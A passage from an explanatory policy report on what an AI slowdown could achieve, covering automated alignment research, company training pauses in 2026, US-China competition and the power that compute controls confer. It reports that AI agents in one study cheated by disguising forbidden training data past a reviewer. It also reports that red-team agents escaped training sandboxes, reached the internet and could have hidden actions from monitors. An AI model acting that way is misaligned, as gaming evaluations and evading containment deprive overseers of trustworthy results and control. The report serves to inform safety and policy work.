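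On all ten failures, the top method also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large, and mostly held up when an automated auditing tool tried to provoke bad behaviour over several turns of conversation. Chen and colleagues disqualified methods that significantly lowered a model's scores in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions, but that check wouldn't catch damage to other abilities.

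#### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures from 28 people, who had worked in AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea, which the researchers then carried out. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and took an average of 6.4 hours to pull ahead.

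The study does not present the comparison between agents and human researchers as a direct contest, because the agents could read their scores and try again, while the humans never saw how their ideas performed and couldn't revise them. The agents' winning method was also the best of roughly 150, and because the scores were noisy, its top score was partly luck. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both improved the safety score and passed the check on other abilities. On the other four, the agents needed 8.6 hours on average to beat the best human idea. Researchers at the leading companies, with more time and resources, might have done better than the people in the study.

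Chen and colleagues take the result as support for dividing the work. People would choose or build the benchmarks, agents would search for promising methods, and people would refine those methods. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, so a search by five agents over 48 hours costs about $960, not counting the chips they train on. The human researchers earned $150 an hour, so a single idea that took the full eight hours cost $1,200.

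Human guidance didn't seem to help the agents either. In 30 runs that started from a human idea, they did about as well as in 30 runs where they chose their own direction. The agents in both sets had read the same published research, though, so they were still building on a lot of human work.

#### What the experiments leave untested

If AGI arrives, people will have to align systems more capable than any they already trust. Chen and colleagues tried a small version of this by asking Claude Sonnet 5 to train an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions and, using only about 2,400 training examples, raised the model's score on a behavioural audit to 65%. The version Anthropic released scored 72%.

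That is impressive, but the two models were close in capability, scoring 156 and 158 on Epoch AI's index. The early version had already received some training related to alignment, and the audit covered only the same ten failures. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about whether a model could align a much more capable successor.

All the experiments used failures that people already knew how to measure. If a more capable model has a new fault, agents have no score to improve until people notice the fault and build a test for it. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the improvements would last through extensive reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Developers rely heavily on this training, and it could undo an earlier fix.

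Agents may also have to wait longer for results. Some failures may appear only when a model works on a task for days. If each test took a day instead of half an hour, five agents each running one test at a time would need 30 days to try 150 methods. More chips would help, but some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Chen and colleagues worry that this will make alignment improve more slowly than capabilities. As Carlsmith argues, it is also a reason to want a delay even if AI systems do nearly all the research.

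People also may not be able to trust the agents. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a better score by chance, but some agents disguised forbidden training data to get it past the reviewer. None of the methods reported in the paper came from cheating. But the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and a more capable agent that wanted to mislead people might tamper with the scoring or hide its failures. On problems without a reliable benchmark, people might not notice.

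This research needs little training compute. Trying 150 methods for half an hour each takes 75 hours on an H200. An H200 is about as fast as an H100, so the total is less than 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, under a thirtieth of what MIRI's draft treaty would allow without approval. Running the agents, however, requires a frontier model and permission to use it for AI research.

### Smarter people and emulated brains

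Some supporters of a long halt, including Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, would use the time to raise human intelligence by biological means instead of doing alignment research on current AI. They want more capable people to attempt alignment later. The plan appeals most to people who think today's researchers couldn't solve alignment, or couldn't recognise a correct solution if an AI system offered one.

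The slowest part of embryo selection is waiting for the children to grow up. Fertility clinics can already rank embryos by genetic scores linked to intelligence, although nobody has followed the resulting children into adulthood. A child conceived in 2027 would be about 25 in 2053 and might need several more years to become a productive researcher. Enhancing adults would be much faster if it worked. But thousands of genetic variants affect intelligence, most of them only slightly, and many probably act while the brain is still developing. Nobody has shown that editing genes in an adult's brain can substantially raise intelligence, so any timetable for enhancing adults is a guess.

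Neither hardware nor software rules would hinder work on enhancing children much. The draft treaty would let scientists keep developing AI for biology and medicine, and the main legal obstacle would be the many national bans on editing the genes of embryos that will become children. But a compute cap alone couldn't hold long enough for this plan to work. If AI methods improved 3x a year for 25 years, the same chips could do work that would have taken nearly a trillion times as many at the start. That extrapolation is too long to be reliable, but it shows why a plan based on enhanced children also needs a lasting halt to research on AI methods.

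Enhancement might also just postpone the conflict over which research to allow. Carlsmith points out that the enhanced researchers would probably have to work on real AI systems eventually, and governments would then face the same questions about which experiments are safe. A 30-year wait would also fail the break-even test for a 20% risk if the test counted only people alive today.

#### Copying a brain

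Whole brain emulation means copying the structure and activity of a particular brain into software, so that the program thinks as the person did. An emulated researcher would start with human values, could be copied many times, and could perhaps run faster than a living brain. To build an emulation, scientists would need a detailed map of the brain's neurons and connections, measurements of how those neurons behave, and a computer powerful enough to run the emulation.

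Progress in mapping brains gives a rough idea of how far away human brain emulation is. Biologists published a map of the 302 neurons of a roundworm in 1986, and a map of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons, in 2024. A human brain has about 86 billion, roughly 600,000 times as many as the fly's. If the largest complete map kept multiplying in size at the average rate of those 38 years, scientists would map a human brain in about 80 years. Better microscopes and AI systems that trace neurons in images should shorten that a lot, perhaps by decades. But emulating a brain takes more than a map. Scientists have had the roundworm's map for 40 years and still can't reproduce everything the worm does.

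AI restrictions would interfere with emulation more than with genetic enhancement. Estimates of the compute needed to run a human brain differ by many orders of magnitude, depending on how much biological detail matters. Even if the low estimates are right, an emulation could require a cluster that the draft treaty would keep in a monitored facility. Research on how brains learn so efficiently might also lead to the kind of low-compute AI method that the treaty's drafters fear. A government that wanted emulation as a safer route would have to fund this research while making sure nobody used it to build AI.

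### Laws, inspections and defences

Governments could use a delay to pass safety laws, train inspectors, and work out how rival states could check on each other. Amodei also wants more time for the public to debate how society should use AI. None of this work takes much compute, but some of it could still be slow. Engineers expect tamper-proof limits on chips to take several years, and legislatures can take years to agree on a definition, although they can act within months when they want to.

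AI systems may not speed up work on restraint very much. Being able to draft a treaty in minutes, for example, doesn't make two governments trust each other. Carlsmith expects AI systems to help in some ways, but he thinks adding a lot of automated labour would probably do less for restraint than for technical research, because restraint depends on the interests and decisions of people and institutions.

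Defences against hackers show a similar gap between technical work and its adoption. While testing its own security, OpenAI found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, that could have let attackers run their own code on other people's systems. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), Brotli's developers had already corrected the underlying error in their source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security risk, but they didn't release a new version until after OpenAI reported the flaw. Everyone who uses Brotli then has to install the update, and a delay gives them time to do so, while faster AI research doesn't.

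Strict rules on AI software could make it harder to defend against cyberattacks, because AI systems now find many security flaws. If a government stopped companies from running their best models, those companies could no longer use them to search for flaws, while criminals with stolen or openly released models could keep searching.

### How companies used their pauses in 2026

AI companies paused parts of their work several times in 2026, which gives some evidence of what people do with extra time. Nearly all of that evidence comes from the companies themselves.

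OpenAI announced in August that it had stopped part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic disclosed on 31 August that it had suspended its riskier training environments, the simulated tasks in which models learn by trial and error, for several weeks. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security work and blocked most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters by default. The reassignments began in April, before the pauses, so a company can evidently move many engineers to security work without pausing training. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune that the pauses were a good first step, but companies still seemed to lack "serious preventative controls".

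#### OpenAI's 11 days

OpenAI paused training again on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The company wanted to find out whether its models could escape their closed training environments. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, it set teams of AI agents to try, and they found ways to escape, move between systems, reach the live internet and communicate between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses, tightened its network restrictions and resumed training on 1 October. It reported that the agents had found no easy way to reach the internet without its monitors detecting them.

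The pause had a narrow aim, and OpenAI could test whether it had met that aim. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes the new safeguards, which include offline environments for training and evaluation. But outsiders haven't confirmed all of the company's repairs. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit that studies AI safety, found several other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI says it has fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups hadn't verified this.

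Containing a model also doesn't align it, since a model that can't get out of its training environment may still be inclined to. OpenAI's statement is mostly about containment.

#### Anthropic's six weeks

Anthropic postponed pre-training from November to January to better protect its model weights and improve the next model's alignment. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It was moving more than 100 others, including senior technical leaders.

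Anthropic set up highly restricted clusters for its most sensitive models and, with Claude's help, began replacing outside software with its own. It was also improving its training data and environments, and checking whether major new methods would make models harder to monitor. The company says it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues. That number is hard to interpret because Mathur doesn't report how serious the issues were or how many Anthropic fixed during the delay. Amodei described the total as typical of what AI systems were uncovering across the industry.

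Other work continued. UA.News reports that Amodei acknowledged smaller research projects would recover some of the lost time, though far from all of it. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic also held back the general release of new advanced models. However, the company had released updated Fable and Mythos models on 9 November.

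Some people doubt that the delay was much of a sacrifice. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic had just finished one round of pre-training and moved on to post-training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that someone inside the company would probably expose a fake pause. Tech Trenches points out that only Anthropic knows the original and new dates, although it had told investors in October about a delay of "more than a month". The blog accepts that the dates probably did move, because a false statement in a share prospectus carries legal risk.

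Even if the delay was entirely genuine, six weeks of work by 100 people is only about 12 person-years. The same people would contribute about 100 person-years if they stayed on safety projects for a year. The reassignment could therefore matter much more than the delay, if it lasts. Amodei says he will extend the delay if he isn't satisfied by January, but Anthropic would be judging its own progress.

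These cases show that companies can stop large projects at short notice and use the time to find and repair real weaknesses. They don't show that a pause makes models better aligned, because neither company has published alignment measurements from before and after the pause. They also don't show what would happen in a pause of several years, when the easy repairs would be finished and staff might start to leave.

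### When a ban blocks the work it is meant to allow

Since a strict halt would also stop much alignment research, Carlsmith argues that a workable system of restraint has to allow safety research and harmless uses. He argues that it also needs a way to decide when developers may move to the next stage. Plans that leave this mechanism until later are simpler, but he thinks governments are less likely to adopt them.

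Automated alignment research makes the problem harder. The agents in Chen and colleagues' experiments tried to raise whatever scores their instructions named. If someone replaced the safety benchmarks with tests of programming or mathematics, much the same system could look for ways to make models more capable. Both kinds of research would use the same chips and similar code, so to tell them apart an inspector would have to look at what the agents were trying to improve. A rule against all AI research by AI systems would be easier to enforce, but it would forbid what may be the fastest way to do alignment research during the delay.

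One compromise could be to let automated researchers work on approved benchmarks in licensed laboratories, where inspectors would read their instructions and logs. This work needs so little compute that governments could allow it under a strict training cap. But the inspectors would need access that companies have so far been reluctant to give.

A freeze also prevents alignment researchers from testing whether their methods work on systems beyond the frozen frontier, though they could still repeat the experiment with Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 on other pairs of existing models. Carlsmith therefore prefers restraint that continues at every level of capability to one long pause followed by a return to the old race. Developers would move up a step each time they met the safety standard. He accepts that a complete stop could still be worthwhile if further progress were extremely dangerous and anything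 more complicated were unworkable.

A total ban suits plans to wait for enhanced researchers or emulated brains, though it would have to last decades. Plans that might be completed in a few years would need exemptions from it.

### Time needed and time gained

The table pairs each use with the least drastic restriction that might gain enough time for it. The figures for time gained come from the earlier estimates for each route, and all assume that the rules work. The figures for how much time each use needs are even less certain. Only the first two rows are based on work that people have done, and the second covers only failures that researchers can already measure.

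| Use of the time | Time it needs | Restriction that might suit it | Time the restriction might gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing security weaknesses | Days to months | A company's own pause | 11 days for repairs in OpenAI's case, but little lasting delay |
| Automated research on measurable alignment failures | About two days of searching per failure on small models, plus time to build benchmarks | A wait of 60 to 90 days before using new models for research | About two to five months |
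| Laws, inspections and tamper-proof chips | Months for some laws, several years for the chips | Holding compute to half its normal growth rate | Five months to a year for each year of normal progress |
| Alignment research on harder problems | A year or two (Amodei) to decades (the treaty's drafters) | A training compute cap | Less than a year to about four years |
| Raising intelligence by choosing embryos | At least 25 years | A compute cap and a research ban together | Decades, if rival states comply throughout |
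| Whole brain emulation | Unknown, probably decades | A compute cap and a research ban, with exemptions for brain research | Decades, if the exemptions don't lead to new AI methods |

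## Whether rivals would catch up and who would hold the controls

A delay also depends on people outside the government's reach, because if the United States slowed AI on its own, a rival might keep going and take the lead. If governments agreed to hold everyone back, somebody would need enough power to enforce the agreement, and might abuse it. Measures that reduce the danger from rivals often increase the risk of such abuse.

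### If only the United States slowed down

Most people who worry about rivals have China in mind. They usually assume that China would continue at its own pace, so every month of American delay would shorten the American lead by a month. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, put the lead at only six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*.

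His estimate of the lead is reasonable. Since 2023, American companies have developed every model that led Epoch AI's capabilities index, and Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. NDTV reported in July 2026 that the UK's AI Security Institute put the gap for openly released Chinese models at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. ChinaTalk adds about two months to Epoch AI's figure, because American companies often use their best models internally for months before releasing them.

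In December 2026, ChinaTalk examined whether China would continue at its own pace. The AI Futures Project, Anton Leicht and Avi Parrack of Forethought had already described how the United States might slow down. ChinaTalk combined such plans with an Institute for Progress estimate of how much Chinese companies gain from American models.

That estimate starts with compute. The leading American companies have about 16 times as much as their Chinese rivals, which the Institute for Progress thinks should put them about 13 months ahead. A rough check is

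lead in months = 12 × log(compute ratio) / log(yearly growth of effective compute)

If effective compute grows 15x a year, a 16-fold advantage amounts to a lead of 12.3 months. If it grows 30x, the lead is 9.8 months. The 13-month estimate is therefore plausible but may be slightly high.

China is only about seven months behind, a smaller gap than its shortage of chips would suggest. The Institute for Progress estimates that distillation recovers about 6.5 months, or half the lead China would otherwise face. 80,000 Hours says distillation helps Chinese companies as much as having four times as many chips. That would reduce a 16-fold chip advantage to a fourfold one, which is worth half as many months because two successive fourfold increases make a 16-fold increase.

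The evidence behind the 6.5 months is thin. It comes partly from experiments with DeepSeek's R1 model. In one study, training a small DeepSeek model on 800,000 examples from the company's most powerful model raised its score on a mathematics test from 14.6% to 45.8%, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. That is a large gain, but a score on one test is hard to convert into months. Saif Khan, a researcher in Washington, separately estimates that the gap could almost double without distillation.

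The AI Futures Project estimated a compute advantage of about five times and expected a lead of three to six months, while the formula gives seven months. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equated a tenfold advantage with a lead of one to two years.

#### Following in the leader's slipstream

ChinaTalk prefers the word "drafting", from cycling, where a rider saves energy by staying close behind the leader. Distillation is one way to do this. A follower can also buy training data and environments a few months later for a fraction of their original price, learn from published research, or steal secrets. It can avoid using compute on approaches the leader has already found useless.

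Simply knowing that something is possible also helps rivals catch up. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release, despite limited public information.

Chinese companies innovate as well as copy. Brookings argues that distillation can improve a model only so far, and that American researchers recognise real innovations in Chinese companies' published work. The Chinese company Moonshot denies that distillation explains the performance of its Kimi K3 model. ChinaTalk accepts that China has made important discoveries, especially in efficiency, but argues that these also spread to American companies, which make many more of their own. It concludes that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow the United States.

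### Limits on inputs and delays in release

A slowdown would therefore take away part of what Chinese companies rely on. How much it set back the United States would depend on whether the government limited the resources companies put into AI research or only restricted when they could release the results.

Suppose the government limited American companies' compute, or their use of AI to automate research, so strictly that their best models stopped improving. China is commonly expected to catch up after seven months in that case. Copying can help a follower catch up with the leader, but not pass it. If China could pass the frontier only by its own efforts, doing so would take 13 to 14 months.

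| American progress | Time until China leads if it keeps its present pace | Time until China leads if copying can't take it past the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Stops completely | 7 months | 13 to 14 months |
| Continues at half speed | 14 months | 26 to 28 months |

The right-hand column is probably too favorable to the United States, because Chinese companies would keep what they had already learned from American models. The column also assumes their own research would continue at the normal rate. ChinaTalk expects limits on inputs to eliminate much of the American lead, but probably not all of it.

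These figures suggest that the United States could pause for 60 to 90 days, and perhaps go at half speed for a year or two, without China catching up. They don't suggest that it could halt alone for several decades, so anyone who thinks alignment needs that long must also explain how to restrain China.

Delays in release work differently. Suppose American companies kept improving their models as fast as before but held each one back for an extra six months. Chinese companies would then have older models to copy. If this set them back by the full six months, customers would still see a seven-month gap between American and Chinese products, but China's distance from the best unreleased American models would grow from about nine months to 15. ChinaTalk expects a smaller effect, with that distance staying about the same or growing a little.

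If a government only delayed the release of models, companies could still use the unreleased models to build better ones, and outside researchers would have less chance to study them. To gain time for safety work, the government would also need to limit inputs.

The same distinction applies to software rules. If the United States alone banned research on new methods, its companies would stop making discoveries while Chinese researchers continued, though with fewer American ideas to borrow. The United States would lose less of its lead if it limited the publication of discoveries instead, because that would slow followers more than leaders.

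### Restricting rivals' chips and access to models

A government could also preserve its lead by slowing its rivals directly. American export controls do this mostly by restricting hardware. According to 80,000 Hours, the United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China, and American chips will supply about two-thirds of Chinese AI compute by the end of 2027.

Chinese companies can legally buy some weaker processors, and in 2026 they bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards that fell just below the export limits. They also rent chips abroad. In 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with hard drives of training data for about 300 servers they had rented there, because sending the data over the internet could have taken months. The Institute for Progress attributes nearly a quarter of China's AI compute to remote access and another fifth to smuggling,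 according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*.

Since November, American restrictions on remote access have covered certain overseas data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing to companies based in China and other restricted countries. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that some operators must obtain permission by 17 February 2027 to continue existing services, and that officials will decide case by case.

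Losing access to rented chips may matter less for China as a whole than it seems. If Chinese companies lost a quarter of their compute, the American compute advantage would rise from 16x to about 21x, which would add only about 1.3 months to China's lag on the Institute for Progress's scale. If they lost the smuggled chips too, the lag would grow by just under three months.

Some companies would suffer much more than average. Moonshot trains its models mainly on rented chips overseas. If it loses access to them completely, it expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Larger companies have stockpiles of Nvidia chips, and middlemen may find data centres in countries that enforce the rule less strictly.

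In the longer run, China's position depends on its own chips. The memory maker CXMT has started producing a type of AI memory that South Korean companies began shipping in 2022, but only a fifth of its output is usable. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that 2027 would be "a critical year" for whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs. Export controls could gain the United States time now while giving China a stronger reason to build a chip industry outside the reach of US rules.

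#### Distillation

Restrictions on distillation take effect sooner than restrictions on chips. Chinese developers use American models' answers mainly in post-training, so losing those answers slows updates to existing models. A chip shortage does more to delay the large pre-training runs behind new flagship models.

American companies now hide much of their models' reasoning and try to block customers who collect answers in bulk. Anthropic says its measures have reduced the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99%. OpenAI says its testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. Neither figure measures how much these defenses have set back Chinese models, and Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around its safeguards.

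A model's coding ability is particularly hard to protect from copying. ChinaTalk points out that when a model edits files or runs tests on a customer's computer, the customer sees every action even if the reasoning is hidden. A rival can train on those actions and check the resulting code automatically. Coding also matters more than most skills, because a model that programs well can help build its successor.

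CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that once one Chinese company has distilled an American model, others can distil the copy. A partial block may therefore protect less than its success rate suggests. Even so, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports an estimate that the gap between American and Chinese models could grow to nine months.

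A complete block might eventually help China. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned his AI researchers from distilling other companies' models, partly because he thought copying could close the gap but would make it hard to overtake the leader. If Chinese companies had to develop their own methods, they might rely less on the United States in future, though they would still have far fewer chips for that work.

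#### No lead may seem large enough

Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, and therefore wants the lead to be as large as possible. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how big a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. She thinks the demand for a bigger lead could become a permanent argument against slowing down.

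Qian also thinks Americans overestimate China's other advantages. China trains many excellent researchers, but of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. Her point is a good reason for the United States to decide in advance how much of its lead it would be willing to give up. Otherwise officials could respond to every increase in the lead by asking for more.

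### Whether China would agree to slow down

An opinion article in The Brussels Times argues that China has good reasons to refuse a slowdown. Its models have been catching up, and the country is adding electricity-generating capacity much faster than the United States. Agreeing now would limit China just as these advantages began to matter.

China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but Qian points out that it lacks advanced chips and memory, which more electricity can't replace. China may also stop catching up if the new restrictions work. If the Chinese government expected to fall further behind, it would have more reason to accept limits on both countries, though it might also suspect that the limits were meant to keep it behind.

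It already has grounds for that suspicion, because Amodei's plan combines pacing with tighter export controls. China's Foreign Ministry dismissed the plan as fearmongering, and the state-run *Global Times* called it a Cold War playbook. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) similarly describes distillation as a widely accepted technique that American companies now treat as theft.

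Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September to set up a line for AI emergencies and to meet again within two months, but they did not agree to slow AI. According to The Brussels Times, Trump said he wanted AI "exactly where it is". An emergency line could help the two governments deal with an accident, but it would not let either check the other's chips or research.

China restricts AI when it sees a reason to. In July, its commerce ministry was reportedly talking with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limiting exports of model weights, according to Trivium China's *Kimi K3 Was So Good It Freaked Out Two Governments*. But Astral Codex Ten argues that Chinese leaders mostly don't believe in superintelligence and expect to win by applying AI in robots, drones and factories. If that is still true, they have little reason to sign a treaty against superintelligence, but they are less likely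 to rush to build it.

### When both sides would hold back

Carlsmith thinks the common description of AI competition as a prisoner's dilemma makes cooperation look harder than it is. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by breaking an agreement whatever the other side does, but he argues that a country that breaks an agreement on AI might also destroy itself.

In his example, a country that builds superintelligence first faces a 50% chance of human extinction and a 50% chance of controlling the world order. If its rival builds it first, the chance of extinction is 60%, and otherwise the rival controls the world order. If neither rushes, the eventual chance of extinction is 10%, and otherwise the world order is somewhere between what each country would want.

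Assigning invented values to these outcomes shows when restraint would last. Suppose a government values extinction at 0, its own world order at 1, its rival's order at 0.5 and a shared order at 0.75. Suppose also that each side would win a race half the time. The table shows the average value for that government.

| | The rival rushes | The rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| The government rushes | 0.35 | 0.50 |
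| The government holds back | 0.20 | 0.675 |

Each government does better by matching its rival, whether the rival rushes (0.35 against 0.20) or holds back (0.675 against 0.50). Racing and mutual restraint are both stable, since neither government would gain by changing course alone. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters can catch a stag together but only a hare alone.

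With these values, a government should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than about 46% likely to do the same. Near that point, a small change in trust can change the decision. If each government announces that the other will certainly cheat, both may race even though both would have preferred to wait.

But mutual restraint isn't always stable. A government would rush, even if it was sure its rival would hold back, if it valued the rival's order at less than a ninth of its own and a shared order halfway between the two. A government that didn't believe in the danger would also rush. For example, if it thought rushing carried a 5% risk and waiting a 1% risk, it would value rushing at 0.95 and waiting at only about 0.74.

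But either country's mistakes could kill everyone, so a race between the two could raise the chance of extinction. If it would raise that chance above about 73%, a government with the values in the table should hold back even if its rival rushed.

Hardware rules are better suited than research rules to keeping trust between the two sides high enough, because secret research is much harder to detect. A country that threw out the inspectors would also often need time to build new data centres. Carlsmith suggests putting approved data centres where other countries could easily attack them if the agreement collapsed. That might deter cheating, but it would increase the danger of war in a crisis.

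### Why permission to resume could expose secrets

An agreement that holds for several years still needs a way to decide when work may continue. Within one country, this is fairly straightforward. A company could submit a safety case to a regulator that employs neutral experts and keeps the company's methods secret. Aviation regulators already approve aircraft without building any themselves, and aircraft makers still compete.

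Carlsmith doubts that rival states could copy this arrangement, because they would fear leaks. If an international body had to approve a new American model, some of its inspectors might work for China, openly or secretly. The American government would then expect any training methods they saw to reach Chinese researchers.

A leak by inspectors checking one project's safety would also shorten the pause, because it could help a less careful project catch up. If methods improved 3x a year, a secret project with a tenth of the leaders' compute would match a frozen frontier in about 2.1 years. Leaked methods three times as efficient as its own would cut that to about 1.1 years.

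Governments could share all their methods, but the leading country would then give up its research advantage. They could forbid any further progress, which would remove the need for safety cases but also prevent many of the experiments the pause is meant to allow. They might find inspectors whom everyone trusts, or use AI systems that examine a model and report only whether it passed. Carlsmith mentions these possibilities without claiming that any would work.

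Secrecy is less of a problem for a fixed compute cap than for rules based on capability or methods, because inspectors enforcing a cap need to know how many operations a developer used, which reveals less than how it used them. The problem returns when someone asks to raise the cap. It arises much earlier under MIRI's draft treaty, because American and Chinese inspectors would read the code of every monitored training run.

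A coalition could avoid sharing secrets by imposing limits on everyone else and approving only its own projects. A few governments would then control both the rules and the most powerful AI.

### The power to control compute

Critics of strict hardware rules fear that the rules could concentrate power even if nobody intends it. Whoever decided who could use the world's AI chips would hold great power over companies, armies and scientific research. A government could cut off its opponents' access to computing while exempting its allies. If that government also had the most capable AI, people might never be able to remove it from power.

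Supporters of hardware rules sometimes compare chips to uranium, which governments already monitor closely. The critics reply that uranium has few uses, so officials can keep it out of weapons by watching mines, enrichment plants and power stations, without monitoring everybody who uses electricity. AI chips have thousands of uses, and nobody has found a technical way to block only the dangerous ones while preserving the privacy of nearly all other users. The critics accept some controls, but mainly object to strict control of the whole supply, especially when democratic institutions are already weakening.

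This danger grows with the number of people the rules cover. A cap that affects only the largest data centres would give officials power over a few companies, much as other safety regulations do. But as training methods improved, governments would have to monitor ever smaller clusters, and the officials' power would grow. A limit that fell from 100,000 chips to a few dozen would give them power over far more people, even if the rule's wording hardly changed.

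Restrictions on research would give officials a different sort of power from control over chips. To enforce them, officials would have to read papers, question scientists and decide which ideas are dangerous, whereas officials who control chips can stop a project without knowing what its researchers think. This is why Carlsmith finds the surveillance of research more frightening. Officials could also misuse a vague ban to target university critics or a favoured company's competitor. But an agency that polices research wouldn't control the machines that run everyone else's AI. A government that adopted both kinds of rule would hold both powers.

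#### Dividing and limiting the power

The simplest protection is to separate the people who approve AI from the people who build it. Carlsmith is fairly comfortable with domestic regulation for this reason. He worries much more about plans to put all advanced AI into a single government or international project, or to let one country, even a democracy, enforce the rules through overwhelming military force.

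Governments could also divide oversight among several independent bodies. One might keep the chip registry while another inspected data centres and courts heard appeals. None could shut down a company without the others' cooperation. This separation would be harder to maintain between countries, because no neutral world authority supervises the regulators. Giving every country a veto would prevent abuse by one state, but it could let a cheating state block an inspection.

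Sunset clauses, which end a law on a set date unless legislators renew it, would make a temporary power less likely to become permanent. They suit domestic rules better than an international halt. If a treaty had a five-year limit, states could prepare to race as soon as it expired, and a large overhang might have built up by then. Governments could reduce this problem by letting emergency powers expire quickly while lifting the limits on training in stages. Publishing each decision and the reason for it would make abuse easier to notice, though officials would have to keep some technical details secret.

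#### The power that AI would concentrate anyway

Leaving AI unregulated could also concentrate power. A company or government that built superintelligence first might gain an enormous economic and military advantage. Carlsmith notes that countries that don't fear misaligned AI might still accept limits to stop one state from dominating militarily. A delay could give legislatures and courts time to prepare.

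For this reason, people have to compare the power of the regulators with the power that AI companies and governments would gain without controls on compute, not with an ideal free market. A narrow rule with several independent overseers might reduce the total concentration of power, but a worldwide system run by one government could easily increase it. Carlsmith leaves the overall effect open and warns against assuming that measures which help with alignment also protect political freedom.

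Carlsmith also warns about authoritarian rivals. He thinks permanent authoritarian rule is plausible and bad enough that the risk of it is a real disadvantage of slowing down. Some advocates of AI safety dismiss competition with China because they think extinction would be far worse than a dictatorship, or doubt that anybody could control superintelligence.

### Building the ability to regulate first

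In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) propose avoiding heavy restrictions for now while quickly building the government's ability to impose good ones. They assume that AI could transform society within ten years, that nobody knows exactly how, and that some oversight will eventually be necessary. They expect recruiting experts, setting up secure testing and writing suitable laws to take years, so a government that waited for clear proof of danger would start too late.

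"Radical" refers to the effort. Winter and Bullock think governments should spend almost any amount of money and political capital on preparation. In their view, even a 5% chance of helping with such an important change could justify a measure's cost. But they would reject measures that significantly slowed innovation. They call a moratorium on data centres bad policy and say it had no realistic chance of becoming law soon.

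They have some support from past cases. In 1992, the United States passed a law on home audio recording that personal computers soon made mostly obsolete. Winter and Bullock also argue that excessive regulation of nuclear power led people to burn more fossil fuels, causing pollution that probably killed hundreds of thousands. These cases show that early rules can fail badly, although a mistake with superintelligence could be much harder to correct than either.

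The plan reduces some of the risk of concentrated power, because a government with experienced staff and good information could choose a narrow rule instead of taking control of the whole industry in a panic. The plan would also help whether the government later regulated hardware or software. For example, inspectors could learn to count compute while other officials studied which research was dangerous.

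Preparation alone gains no time, however, because chips will keep spreading and methods will keep improving while the government hires experts. To keep a future compute cap possible, officials might need to require tracking on new chips now, even if this burdens companies somewhat. Winter and Bullock want to keep burdens on companies negligible, so governments might have to choose between keeping a cap possible and avoiding early regulation.

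Officials who learned how powerful AI might become could also decide to race faster, and a later government could use the new inspectors and emergency powers against its opponents. Legislators would therefore need to limit those powers before a crisis, while they could still debate the limits and no agency depended on the powers.
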